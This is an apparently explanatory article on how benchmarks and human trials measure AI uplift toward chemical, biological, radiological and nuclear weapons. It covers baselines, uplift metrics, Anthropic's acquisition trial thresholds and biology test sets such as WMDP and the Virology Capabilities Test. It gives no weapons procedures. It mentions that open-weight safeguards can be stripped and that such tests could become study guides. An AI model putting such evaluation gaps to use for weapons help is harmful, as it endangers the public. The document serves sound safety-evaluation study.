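# Benchmarks as baselines for measuring AI uplift toward weapons of mass destruction

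## What uplift means and how a test could measure it

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are the four kinds of weapon that governments usually count as weapons of mass destruction. Chemical weapons injure or kill people with toxic substances. Biological weapons use living organisms or their toxins to cause disease or death. Radiological weapons harm people with radiation or contaminate a place, without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. All four are hard to make, partly because few people have the necessary expertise. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain technical subjects to beginners and suggest why an experiment failed, so developers and governments want to know how much of the difficulty these systems remove.

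Researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in what a person can do with an AI system over what the same person could do with other available tools. The comparison matters because a good deal of information about weapons of mass destruction is already in libraries and on the open web. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that a model that only repeats this information, however accurately, is unlikely to change what anyone can do, though they also count a large saving of time as uplift. Definitions vary somewhat. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, restrict the term to non-specialists and measure uplift against public tools alone. News coverage tends to define the term more loosely. FedScoop's *Scale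 publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes uplift as help beyond what the person already knows, which a good textbook would also provide.

Uplift can be expressed as a difference or a ratio between success rates, and the two can leave very different impressions. If 2% of people complete a task with internet access alone and 10% do with a model as well, the difference is eight percentage points and the ratio is five. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure than the internet alone did, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Without the two underlying success rates, a reader cannot tell whether success rose from, say, 1% to almost 5% or from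 20% to almost 100%.

### Benchmarks and baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, given in the same way to every model. The best-known example in this field is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions with 1,273 items on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its proxy questions cover safer knowledge that is meant to stand in for the hazardous kind. Such a test is useful because it stays the same while the models change. Ackerman and colleagues say developers need a consistent standard to see how a model's potential for misuse changes over time.

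A score means little without a baseline to compare it with, and "baseline" can mean at least three things. An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same tasks without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses this baseline, charting the best models' results on biological and chemical benchmarks as a percentage of expert performance. An internet-only control is the score of people who may search the web but may not use a language model. The AI Security Institute's comparison used this kind of control. A reference model is an earlier or openly available model whose score is compared with those of later models.

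These comparisons measure different things. Beating the expert baseline means a model answered more questions correctly than specialists did, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could use the answers. A model that only equals a reference model may add little to what people can already download, but the reference model may be dangerous too. To measure uplift, a test must compare an internet-only control group with a similar group that has the model.

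### Knowledge, ability, willingness and uplift

A test may show what a model knows, what it can do, which requests it refuses, or what a person achieves with its help. Much confusion in public discussion comes from treating these four findings as one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the safety testing of a language model named Beam, distinguishes them in its section on biological weapons, which considers evidence on knowledge, agentic tasks (those the model carries out itself over several steps), refusals and human uplift.

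Most benchmarks, such as WMDP, measure knowledge. The Beam report cautions that a higher score on WMDP's chemistry questions does not by itself demonstrate any operational capability with chemical weapons. A system that answers questions about a procedure may still lack the ability to carry it out, which requires choosing the tools, working through the stages in order and recovering from its own mistakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what they do reliably in real tasks.

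A model's willingness to answer depends more on its training and filters than on its competence, so a test should measure the two separately. The company Scale AI tested roughly 30 models on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it built with a US government testing centre. The models were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. FedScoop reports that Scale AI also found that models answered most of the questions they had themselves classed as "dual-use", meaning open to harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Willingness can also change after a model is released, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can remove many of its safeguards.

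Uplift depends on the person as well as the model, and this is where results diverge most. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Biology novices with access to models reached 28%, better than the experts but about half the models' own scores. These numbers come from separate studies and allow only a rough comparison, but the novices evidently did not submit many of the correct answers the models could produce. The advantage shrank further in a laboratory. When the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal experience tasks relevant to producing a virus, four of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only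 group.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar split in a study that tested only planning. In it, 527 non-specialists drew up plans for simulated attacks, some with a model and some with only a search engine. Expert reviewers rated the model's instruction as equal to a specialist teacher's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on which of four kinds of weapon was involved. Yet only the radiological plans improved enough over the search-engine group's to meet the study's standard for uplift.

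If measuring uplift requires people, a question set for models can at best estimate it indirectly. Such an estimate is useful because human trials are slow and expensive, and newer models overtake the ones that participants used. Researchers who studied real weapons work could also breach security laws or treaties, so they mostly substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty. A benchmark costs little to run again on the day a new model appears.

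The two methods could in principle work together. Researchers would give the same tasks to specialists without AI, to novices with only the internet, to novices with the internet and a model, and to the model alone. Uplift would be the difference between the two novice groups' scores. If uplift rose and fell with the model's solo score over several generations of models, developers could use the solo score, which is cheaper to measure, to estimate uplift between human trials. If it did not, a rising solo score would not show that uplift had risen.

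### Why developers and governments want one

The companies that build the most capable models have published safety policies that tie precautions to capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines these as levels of capability at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to restrict access or add protections, such as filters on users' questions and the model's answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that this industry uses capability thresholds where other industries use explicit limits on acceptable risk.

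Such definitions rest on words like "significantly" or, in Amazon's policy, "material uplift" (*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, 2026). To test for uplift, evaluators have to turn these words into numbers. Gupta and colleagues required an improvement to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. A different cut-off would also have been defensible and might have changed the verdict. Many thresholds for CBRN and cyber risks also leave it unclear whether they concern the model's own capability or what a user of a given skill can do with it (*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 2026).

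For a company in this position, a benchmark works best as a screen. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) argue that poor results are a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, while strong results are highly ambiguous. A developer can therefore skip further testing after a low score, but cannot conclude from a high score that the model has crossed a threshold. This kind of doubt led several companies to add safeguards as a precaution in 2025.

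Governments, by contrast, want to follow the trend across all companies, including those that test little or publish nothing. The AI Security Institute summarised two years of its measurements in a first trends report in December 2025, and the British government has since announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. In the United States, a similar aim led to DualChem. Scale AI's head of policy, whose company builds such tests and has an interest in selling them, told FedScoop that governments need their own questions that are new to every model.

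### What a reliable benchmark would have to do

A test of uplift would have to represent the real obstacles to obtaining a weapon of mass destruction. Besides understanding the science, a person would need materials, equipment and a place to work, and would have to avoid discovery. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a SecureBio researcher says that most biological evaluations concentrate on laboratory guidance and that the operational side is less well understood. A commentary in TIME argues that pandemic viruses, the subject of most concern, cannot stand in for chemical or other weapons.

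Counting correct answers can also hide the obstacle that matters. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails three quarters of a test's questions on practical know-how, which looks reassuring, but whose correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. They also note that, as far as they know, nobody who writes these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so benchmark writers have to infer from past cases which steps are hard.

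A useful test must also distinguish one model from another. It can't do this once it is saturated, meaning that models score so near the maximum that the remaining differences are uninformative. Ho and Berg judged that by June 2025, two of the three benchmarks developers used most often for biological risk were largely saturated. Writing harder questions would address this, but it makes results harder to compare over the years, which is another requirement. A new test has no results for older models unless someone runs them on it under the same conditions and with the same scoring.

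Outsiders should also be able to check the result. Ho and Berg show how hard this can be with an example from Anthropic's published account of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet, and the internet-only group scored 25%. It named a fivefold improvement as one sign of significant additional risk. That would be a score of 125%, which is possible only if the scale goes above 100%. Anthropic had not given the range, and leaving it out seems unlikely to protect anyone.

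Other details do need protection, because the last requirement is that a benchmark must not help an attacker. A public set of difficult questions with correct answers, chosen by specialists for their relevance to weapons, would be a study guide. This requirement directly conflicts with checkability. One option is to use proxy questions, such as those in WMDP, but they move the test further from the danger it is supposed to track. Another is to keep the questions secret, which requires the public to trust whoever holds them.

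### Who says that such benchmarks are lacking

Researchers who disagree about the danger agree that the tests are inadequate. Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies and concluded that existing evaluations do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the evaluations reveal so little either way. They still thought the risk plausible enough to justify precautions. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user. They warn that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security, and they too call for better ones. Their evidence is a set of dialogues with three models, whose guidance they assessed themselves. The dialogues are better evidence of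 what the models could explain than of what a novice would have achieved with the explanation.

The complaint has continued in 2026. Gupta and colleagues write that CBRN evaluations differ so much in their participants, baselines and scoring that their results are difficult to compare. They propose their own framework as the solution, and their co-authors include Ackerman, who made a related case the year before, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The Singapore Consensus, which has no such framework to promote and covers AI testing in general, finds that current methods have persistent difficulty predicting real-world behaviour and worst-case risks. The International AI Safety Report says that present evaluations may either underestimate or overestimate the risk for biological and chemical weapons.

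## Choosing a baseline and keeping it fixed as models change

To measure uplift across several generations of models, researchers first fix the tasks, the scoring rule, the time limit and the tools that participants may use. They then score a control group that has only the internet and a similar group that also has a model. When a new model comes out, they repeat the comparison on the same test.

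Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses an internet-only control because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. This control is hard to hold constant between rounds of testing. People remember a test they have taken, so each round needs new participants, and if the new ones are more skilled, scores will rise even if the models have not improved. Random assignment does not prevent this, because it only makes the two groups within a round comparable.

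The models can also change during a single round. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between the two conditions on successive tasks over two months, so each served as their own comparison. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked in only one condition. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, and the researchers made it available. Only 11% of participants used it, with no significant effect on the results, but a more popular or more capable new model could have made it unclear which models the study had measured.

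### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Besides the difference and the ratio, researchers can express uplift as an odds ratio. If *c* is the control group's success rate and *a* is the success rate of the group with AI, then:

- difference = *a* − *c*
- ratio = *a* / *c*
- odds ratio = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] / [*c* / (1 − *c*)]

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At a 10% success rate the odds are 1 to 9, and at 40% they are 2 to 3, which is six times as high. The three measures can disagree about the same results, as two invented cases show:

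| Control group | Group with AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 4.0 |

If a thousand people attempted the task in each case, AI would add 300 successes both times. Someone who wants to know how many more people could complete a dangerous task would therefore treat the cases as equal. The ratio makes the first case look much worse, because successes rise from 100 to 400, compared with 500 to 800 in the second. The ratio is useful to an analyst who already has an estimate of how often attempts succeed and needs a number to multiply it by. The odds ratio is harder to interpret, but logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces it directly. When success is rare in both groups, the odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the ordinary ratio is 2.0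 and the odds ratio is 2.02.

Zhang and colleagues reported results in which the difference and the ratio between groups give opposite answers about which of two tests the models helped with more. On the Virology Capabilities Test, average accuracy was 5.1% for control participants and 27.7% for participants with models. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a related set of questions on laboratory work, it was 10.4% and 41.3%. The difference was larger on the pathogen test (31 percentage points against 23), but the ratio was larger on the virology test (5.4 against 4.0).

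The study's headline finding, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, seems to present an odds ratio as if it were a ratio of accuracies. The confidence interval given for it is for an odds ratio, and the statistically adjusted accuracies, about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, give a ratio of about 3.4. This doesn't affect the finding that models helped, but anyone who compares 4.16 with a ratio of accuracies from another study will overstate the effect.

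The measures also have different upper limits. If the control group succeeds 25% of the time, the difference can't exceed 75 percentage points and the ratio can't exceed 4. In general, the ratio can't exceed 1/*c*, where *c* is the control group's success rate, so a better control group lowers the maximum. The odds ratio has no upper limit. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio and the odds ratio are undefined and only the difference is usable.

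### Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial

The limit on ratios became a practical problem in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company's account of its safety tests, describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

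Anthropic's threat analysis had produced two cut-offs for this trial. Uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while uplift of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Ho and Berg questioned the fivefold cut-off because five times the baseline of 25% is 125%, and the scale ends at 100%. Even perfect plans from everyone would reach only 4 times the baseline.

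The alternative criterion also requires a score above 100%. If raw uplift means the difference between the scores, the assisted group would have needed 25% plus 80 points, or 105%. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may instead have divided the difference by the assisted group's score. The result equals 1 minus the inverse of the ratio, so a raw uplift of 0.8 is equivalent to a ratio of 5 and again requires a score of 125%.

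One innocent explanation is that the rubric allows scores above 100%. Another is that Anthropic chose the multiple before it knew how well the control group would do, since a fivefold improvement is possible over any control score up to 20%. Anthropic confirms neither, but it says that in its uplift studies it grades how close a participant's work came to a working solution, which suggests a natural maximum. The card's September 2025 revision still does not state the range. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 no longer listed the acquisition trial among its biological tests. It listed a virology trial aimed at a higher capability threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes.

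The control group's score also limits the possible uplift ratio in later trials. *Section 2*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports average scores in a virology uplift trial of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for the best-assisted group. If the maximum score is 1, no model could have produced a ratio above 3.7 in that trial.

After the acquisition trial, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections, although the model's 2.53 was below both the unreachable cut-off and the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable. Anthropic judged the result close enough that it could not rule out the need for those protections. The episode still shows a risk in stating thresholds as multiples. A company that relied on the fivefold rule alone would have received no warning, even if its model had helped every participant to a perfect score. Multiplying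 the threshold by the control score before the trial is over would show that the cut-off is out of reach.

The ratio was also imprecise. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the assisted group, without saying whether the margins describe the spread among participants or the uncertainty of the averages. If they describe the uncertainty of the averages, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50% to 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% to 12%). Those extremes are unlikely, but they show how sensitive a ratio is to a small control score. With groups this small, one or two unusually able people could also change the ratio considerably.

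The percentages are also shares of the available points, not success rates, so a plan that scores 63% does not have a 63% chance of working. Anthropic found that all participants made critical failures. If one critical failure is enough to ruin a plan, no group produced a workable plan, and the trial found better plans but no additional success. A doubled score should therefore not be taken to mean that the danger has doubled, but partial credit is still useful for following a trend because it can reveal progress well before anyone succeeds.

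The threshold had also changed since the previous model, from an absolute score to a multiple of the control group's score, and comparisons between the two models have to allow for this. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had said in advance that an average of 80% in the assisted group would indicate the capability it was worried about, according to the model's system card as quoted in *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a LessWrong discussion. That threshold can be reached whatever the control group scores, but it ignores how much of the 80% people could have achieved without the model.

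Anthropic did keep the scoring comparable. Deloitte had updated its rubric between the rounds, and Anthropic reported a figure for Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the new version, 1.53 times, alongside those for the newer models. Researchers can rescore earlier work this way only if they keep the participants' original answers as well as the scores. The comparison between the two newer models was less fair, because the Sonnet 4 group used an early version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one.

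### When the control group improves

The help available to an "internet-only" control group can change from year to year even if the group's instructions stay the same. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so a participant may receive a language model's help without opening a chatbot. This would raise the control group's score and lower the measured uplift, even though the model under test is as helpful as before.

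Researchers can try to keep the control group from getting AI help. Zhang and colleagues told their control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI Overview. They also logged all use of models on the study's own platform, though they could not rule out use elsewhere. They thought cheating was unlikely because most participants on the written tasks were hourly staff who worked in person and got no bonus for good answers. Researchers running a large remote study with prizes would have less reason to be confident. Blocking AI summaries also leaves in the web pages that people have written with a model's help, and there is no practical way to remove all of those from search results.

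Alternatively, researchers can let the control group use the internet as it is and accept that its score will rise. Whether this is a mistake depends on the research question. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, 10% of novices completed a task with the internet in the first year. The researchers kept this result as a frozen control and also ran a new control group each year.

| Year | Frozen control | Current control | With the newest model | Uplift over frozen control | Uplift over current control |
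|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 20 points (3.0 times) | 20 points (3.0 times) |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 45% | 35 points (4.5 times) | 25 points (2.3 times) |
| 3 | 10% | 35% | 60% | 50 points (6.0 times) | 25 points (1.7 times) |

Uplift grows every year when measured against the frozen control, but against the current control the difference levels off and the ratio falls. A developer could truthfully report that its newest model offers less relative uplift than its predecessors, even though the share of novices who can complete the task has doubled over the same period. Of the 50-point gain over the frozen control in the third year, 25 points are what the newest model adds to the current internet, and the other 25 come from improvements in the internet itself.

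A developer deciding whether to release another model has good reason to use the current control, which estimates what people could do if it withheld the model. A government that wants to know how far the barrier to a weapon has fallen needs the frozen control. Neither control shows how much of the internet's improvement is due to AI, since websites and ordinary search may have improved as well. To estimate AI's share, researchers would need an additional group that uses the current internet with AI answers blocked.

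In 2025, Anthropic seems to have wanted a fixed baseline, since its definition of the threat measures success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. But it described the acquisition trial's control group as limited to "basic internet resources", not to 2023 material. Storing old human results is easier than recreating an earlier internet for new participants, which would be difficult. Anthropic stored results for a separate set of 33 knowledge questions, comparing models with answers it had collected in the summer of 2024 from novices, people with relevant degrees and people with relevant doctorates. Such results remain usable as long as the questions do not change and the graders apply the same standards to old and new answers.

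### Open-weight models as the reference

Some developers compare their model with other models instead of with people. Reflection AI did this when it assessed its model Beam before releasing the weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", defined as no material shift in the balance between attack and defence, and no material expansion of the threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. The rating therefore describes what Beam adds to the models people can already download, not how much those models help someone who otherwise has only the internet.

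Reflection tested Beam against 12 open models. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Beam came first with 61%, and the next model, GLM-5.2, scored 60.7%. The test has 100 questions and each model took it three times, so the gap is one answer in 300. The expert baseline on the same test was 31%. Beam thus appears almost identical to the best open model and 30 points better than experts, and its rating depends on the comparison with open models. On two tests of general biology, Beam ranked eighth of the 13 models, and on two tasks that required several steps with tools, it ranked eleventh on average.

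Reflection also ran a small trial with people, again comparing Beam with an open model, Kimi K3. Twenty participants without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for a difficult virology task. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no other source of help. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but a single Kimi user who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but acknowledges that the sample was small and the result was not statistically significant.

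The trial can't measure uplift directly because it had no internet-only group. The low scores offer some reassurance, since a control group could hardly have scored lower. But a test on which 17 of 20 people score zero is nearly as uninformative as a saturated one, and it doesn't show whether the models were unhelpful or the task was too hard to complete in five hours. Participants might also have done better if they could have combined a model with web searches.

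Reflection considered all its evidence, including how often Beam refused dangerous requests, and judged the model's contribution to biological-weapons capability to be "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Its figures broadly support that statement. But this reasoning becomes a problem when many developers apply it in turn, because each open model joins the baseline for the next.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best open model scores 30% on a fixed test and that developers treat any gain of less than 5 points over the best open model available as immaterial. A developer releases a model that scores 33%, and the next release scores 36%. After ten such releases, each 3 points above the last, the best open model scores 60%. Every developer has followed the rule, but the total gain is 30 points. If the developers had kept the original model as a fixed reference, the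 second release would have counted as material, because it scored 6 points higher.

Small steps are hard to detect as well as easy to excuse. On a test with 100 questions, a 3-point gain means three more correct answers, well within the variation expected from choosing different questions. Each developer in the example could say that its model was not statistically distinguishable from the previous one, even though the tenth model would plainly differ from the original.

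There is still a serious case for the open-weight baseline. An attacker can already download a capable model, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that compared its model only with the internet of 2023 would therefore count help that other companies' models already provide as uplift from its own. If Reflection had withheld Beam, an attacker seeking the knowledge covered by the pathogen test could have used GLM-5.2 and lost almost nothing, while legitimate users would have lost a model. Reflection adds in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that open weights let outside researchers inspect a model, look for vulnerabilities and make it safer.

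This reasoning defends a single release better than the whole series, because the first of the ten developers could not have cited models released later. It also assumes that equal scores mean equal usefulness. Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. If that is right, more people could afford to use Beam than a rival with the same score, and a benchmark that counts correct answers would not measure that difference.

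Companies that keep their weights private make similar comparisons with their own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. The argument from availability is weaker here because a company that hosts both models can restrict or withdraw both if the older one turns out to be more dangerous than the company believed.

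Open models are also useful as frozen references because a researcher can store the weights and run the same model on a new test years later, whereas a hosted model may disappear. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, a study of safeguards on biology assistants, Mahato (2026) committed in advance to checking his results with a particular hosted model from a different provider. The model became unavailable before he could collect any data, and his rules did not allow a substitute. A developer could avoid both this problem and the ten-step one by reporting two figures for each release: the gain over the best open model at the time and the gain over a stored model that stays the same across releases.

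### Linking a saturated test to its successor

Even a stored reference model is of little use on a saturated test, and scores on a harder replacement have no obvious relation to scores on the old test. Ho and Berg value benchmarks as the only evaluations that people can easily compare over time and between companies, but replacing a benchmark could make those comparisons harder.

Educational examiners have the same difficulty when they replace an exam, and one of their solutions carries over. They find candidates who have taken both versions and use those results to convert scores from one to the other. The candidates here would be models. Suppose that three models have taken both tests, with these invented results:

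| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 49% |

The gap in percentage points between the two tests varies by model, but the ratio of the odds is nearly constant. Model A's odds of a correct answer are 2.33 on the old test and 0.25 on the new one, a factor of about 9.3, and the factor is almost the same for B and C. An evaluator can use this factor to convert other scores. A retired model that scored 50% on the old test would be expected to score about 10% on the new one, so the evaluator can keep the earlier part of the trend. Two later models that score 60% and 75% on the new test would be expected to score about 93% and 97% on the old one. The old test would have shown their 15-point improvement as only three or four points.

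The conversion assumes that the two tests measure the same ability, so that a model's strength on one predicts its strength on the other. If they measure different abilities, the conversion can depend on which model is used. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, Kimi K3 scores 59.3% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 60% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which would suggest that the two are about equally hard. Beam scores 48.5% and 61%, which would suggest that the pathogen test is much easier. These tests cover different subjects and nobody has proposed linking them, but a successor test that shifted its emphasis from general knowledge to laboratory troubleshooting could create the same problem. Using many models would reduce the influence of any one of them, but it would not fix a link between tests of different abilities.

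Near the top of a scale, a single question has a large effect on the odds of a correct answer. On a 100-question test, going from 97 to 98 correct raises those odds by half. The linking models therefore need to score in the middle range of both tests, and evaluators should introduce the new test while the old one still distinguishes between models. Evaluators also have to run both tests under the same conditions. Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 ten worked examples before each question on the Virology Capabilities Test, while Reflection gave Beam none, so the two companies' scores could not be linked without a new run.

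That test already has a second version. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the July 2026 edition, which has 279 questions instead of the original 322, and Reflection ran only the 107 that do not require images. Experts scored 21.1% on this subset, close to the 22.1% reported for the original. Beam scored 52% on the subset, while other recent models scored 55% to 61% on a different set of questions. Someone would have to run the same models on both sets before inferring a decline. Outsiders may be unable to do this for private tests, since Ho and Berg found that the public rarely learns how one company's model performs on another company's test.

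Linking two tests through models' scores also reveals little about how people's scores on them compare. Experts scored about the same on the molecular biology and pathogen tests, 33% and 31%, although Beam scored far higher on the pathogen test. If evaluators had used Beam's results to estimate the experts' pathogen score from their molecular biology score, the estimate would have been much too high. The same error could occur with a control group. A frozen internet-only score applies only to the test on which people earned it, and setting an equivalent baseline on a successor test requires new participants, ideally including some who take both tests without a model.

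## How biological question sets are built

Developers have more tests to choose from for biology than for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they rely heavily on the biology tests. Ho and Berg reviewed AI companies' safety reports in June 2025 and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Older tests mostly cover facts that a student could look up, while later ones cover practical laboratory know-how or require the model to carry out a task on a computer.

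### Multiple-choice tests of published knowledge

WMDP came out in 2024 with 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*. The version now in use has 3,668, more than half of them on cybersecurity. The centre, a research non-profit, worked with Scale AI to bring together the academics and technical consultants who wrote the questions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in the accompanying paper, also called *The WMDP Benchmark*, that the work cost more than $200,000, or about $55 a question.

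The writers began by outlining how an attack would develop. In biology, an attacker would conceive a threat, design, build and test it, learn from the results and release it. The writers then drafted questions on what someone might need to know at each stage, mostly about agents that could cause a pandemic. Each question has four possible answers and was checked by at least two experts from different organisations. Because the set is public, the writers chose questions about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one part of it. Li and colleagues accept that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine separate facts into the right sequence of steps.

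WMDP is also meant to test "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a trained model. Researchers apply a removal method, then check that the model's WMDP score falls and that its scores on general tests do not. This is why the questions concentrate on offensive knowledge: a model that had forgotten biosafety procedures would be less useful to legitimate laboratories. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a new removal method, still uses WMDP this way, pairing it with a general test of 57 academic subjects to detect unwanted damage. This second use complicates tracking risk over time. If a developer has tuned its removal method on WMDP's questions, a low score may show only that the model has lost those particular facts.

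A more basic problem with using WMDP to measure uplift is that an internet-only control group could look up many of the answers. Li and colleagues write that the questions on building a biological agent mainly cover knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find online. Early results fit this concern. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of WMDP correctly, while studies of several models from that period found no significant uplift over the internet alone.

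LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, also dates from 2024. FutureHouse, a research organisation, made it to test whether AI systems could usefully assist biologists, not whether they could be dangerous. Its multiple-choice questions cover skills such as interpreting figures, working with DNA sequences and planning experiments. For the ProtocolQA section, FutureHouse planted errors in published laboratory protocols and asked the model to find the errors.

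Planting errors in a protocol is an easy way to make questions with known answers, but Ho and Berg doubt that it measures much that is relevant to weapons. The planted errors may not resemble the mistakes people make in a laboratory. A person with internet access could also read the correct protocol and never see the error. A model that finds every error has shown that it knows the correct procedure, which the control group could look up.

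Developers have nonetheless used both tests as a first check. The safety policy of the technology company G42, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), names LAB-Bench and WMDP's biology questions as preliminary evaluations. For more in-depth evaluation, the policy proposes comparing models with experts on questions about weapons development and, more ambitiously, having people do safe laboratory work with and without a model. OpenAI has kept using ProtocolQA but changed its format. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), a safety report on a model for the life sciences, lists an open-ended version in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing one.

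### Troubleshooting in the virology laboratory

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to *Biological weapons development*, a page on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, the questions had to be important for competent laboratory work and hard to answer by searching the web. Experts reviewed one another's questions to validate them.

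Some of SecureBio's question sets require the model to select every correct option, and the rest require a written answer that SecureBio grades with a rubric. Both formats are stricter than multiple choice with one correct answer out of four.

The expert baseline of 22.1% is surprisingly low, since the virologists had internet access and answered only questions in their own specialties. Models answer the whole set, so the comparison favours the humans if anything. The baseline is probably low because the knowledge is obscure and the format is strict. An expert who identifies most of the correct options but misses one gets the question wrong.

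Ho and Berg consider this test substantially more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, mainly because it deliberately targets tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to write down) relevant to making animal pathogens. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general, and its questions are more artificial and less difficult. WMDP's questions often seemed to them like a science quiz, and they think this may be because its makers wanted a tool for unlearning research.

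The ranking is persuasive, but it covers only three written tests. People learn some tacit knowledge by handling cells and equipment, and a written question can't test whether someone has it. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate how much this physical skill matters, and they regard a score above the experts' as a reason to take the risk more seriously. They still doubt that any set of questions can show uplift.

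Models now score more than twice the expert average. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 48%, according to TakeOverBench. According to *RSP Evaluations*, the third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in 2026, and the models Anthropic compared with it scored 40% or more. Later in the year, other models reached about 60%. SecureBio has tested an unreleased model that did better than every other model it had tried.

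Refusals make some of the newer rankings less certain. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology Capabilities Tests, only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 outscored the unreleased model after a correction for refusals. Those two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, so their lead depends on the questions they answered, which may have been easier or harder than the rest.

### From answering questions to carrying out tasks

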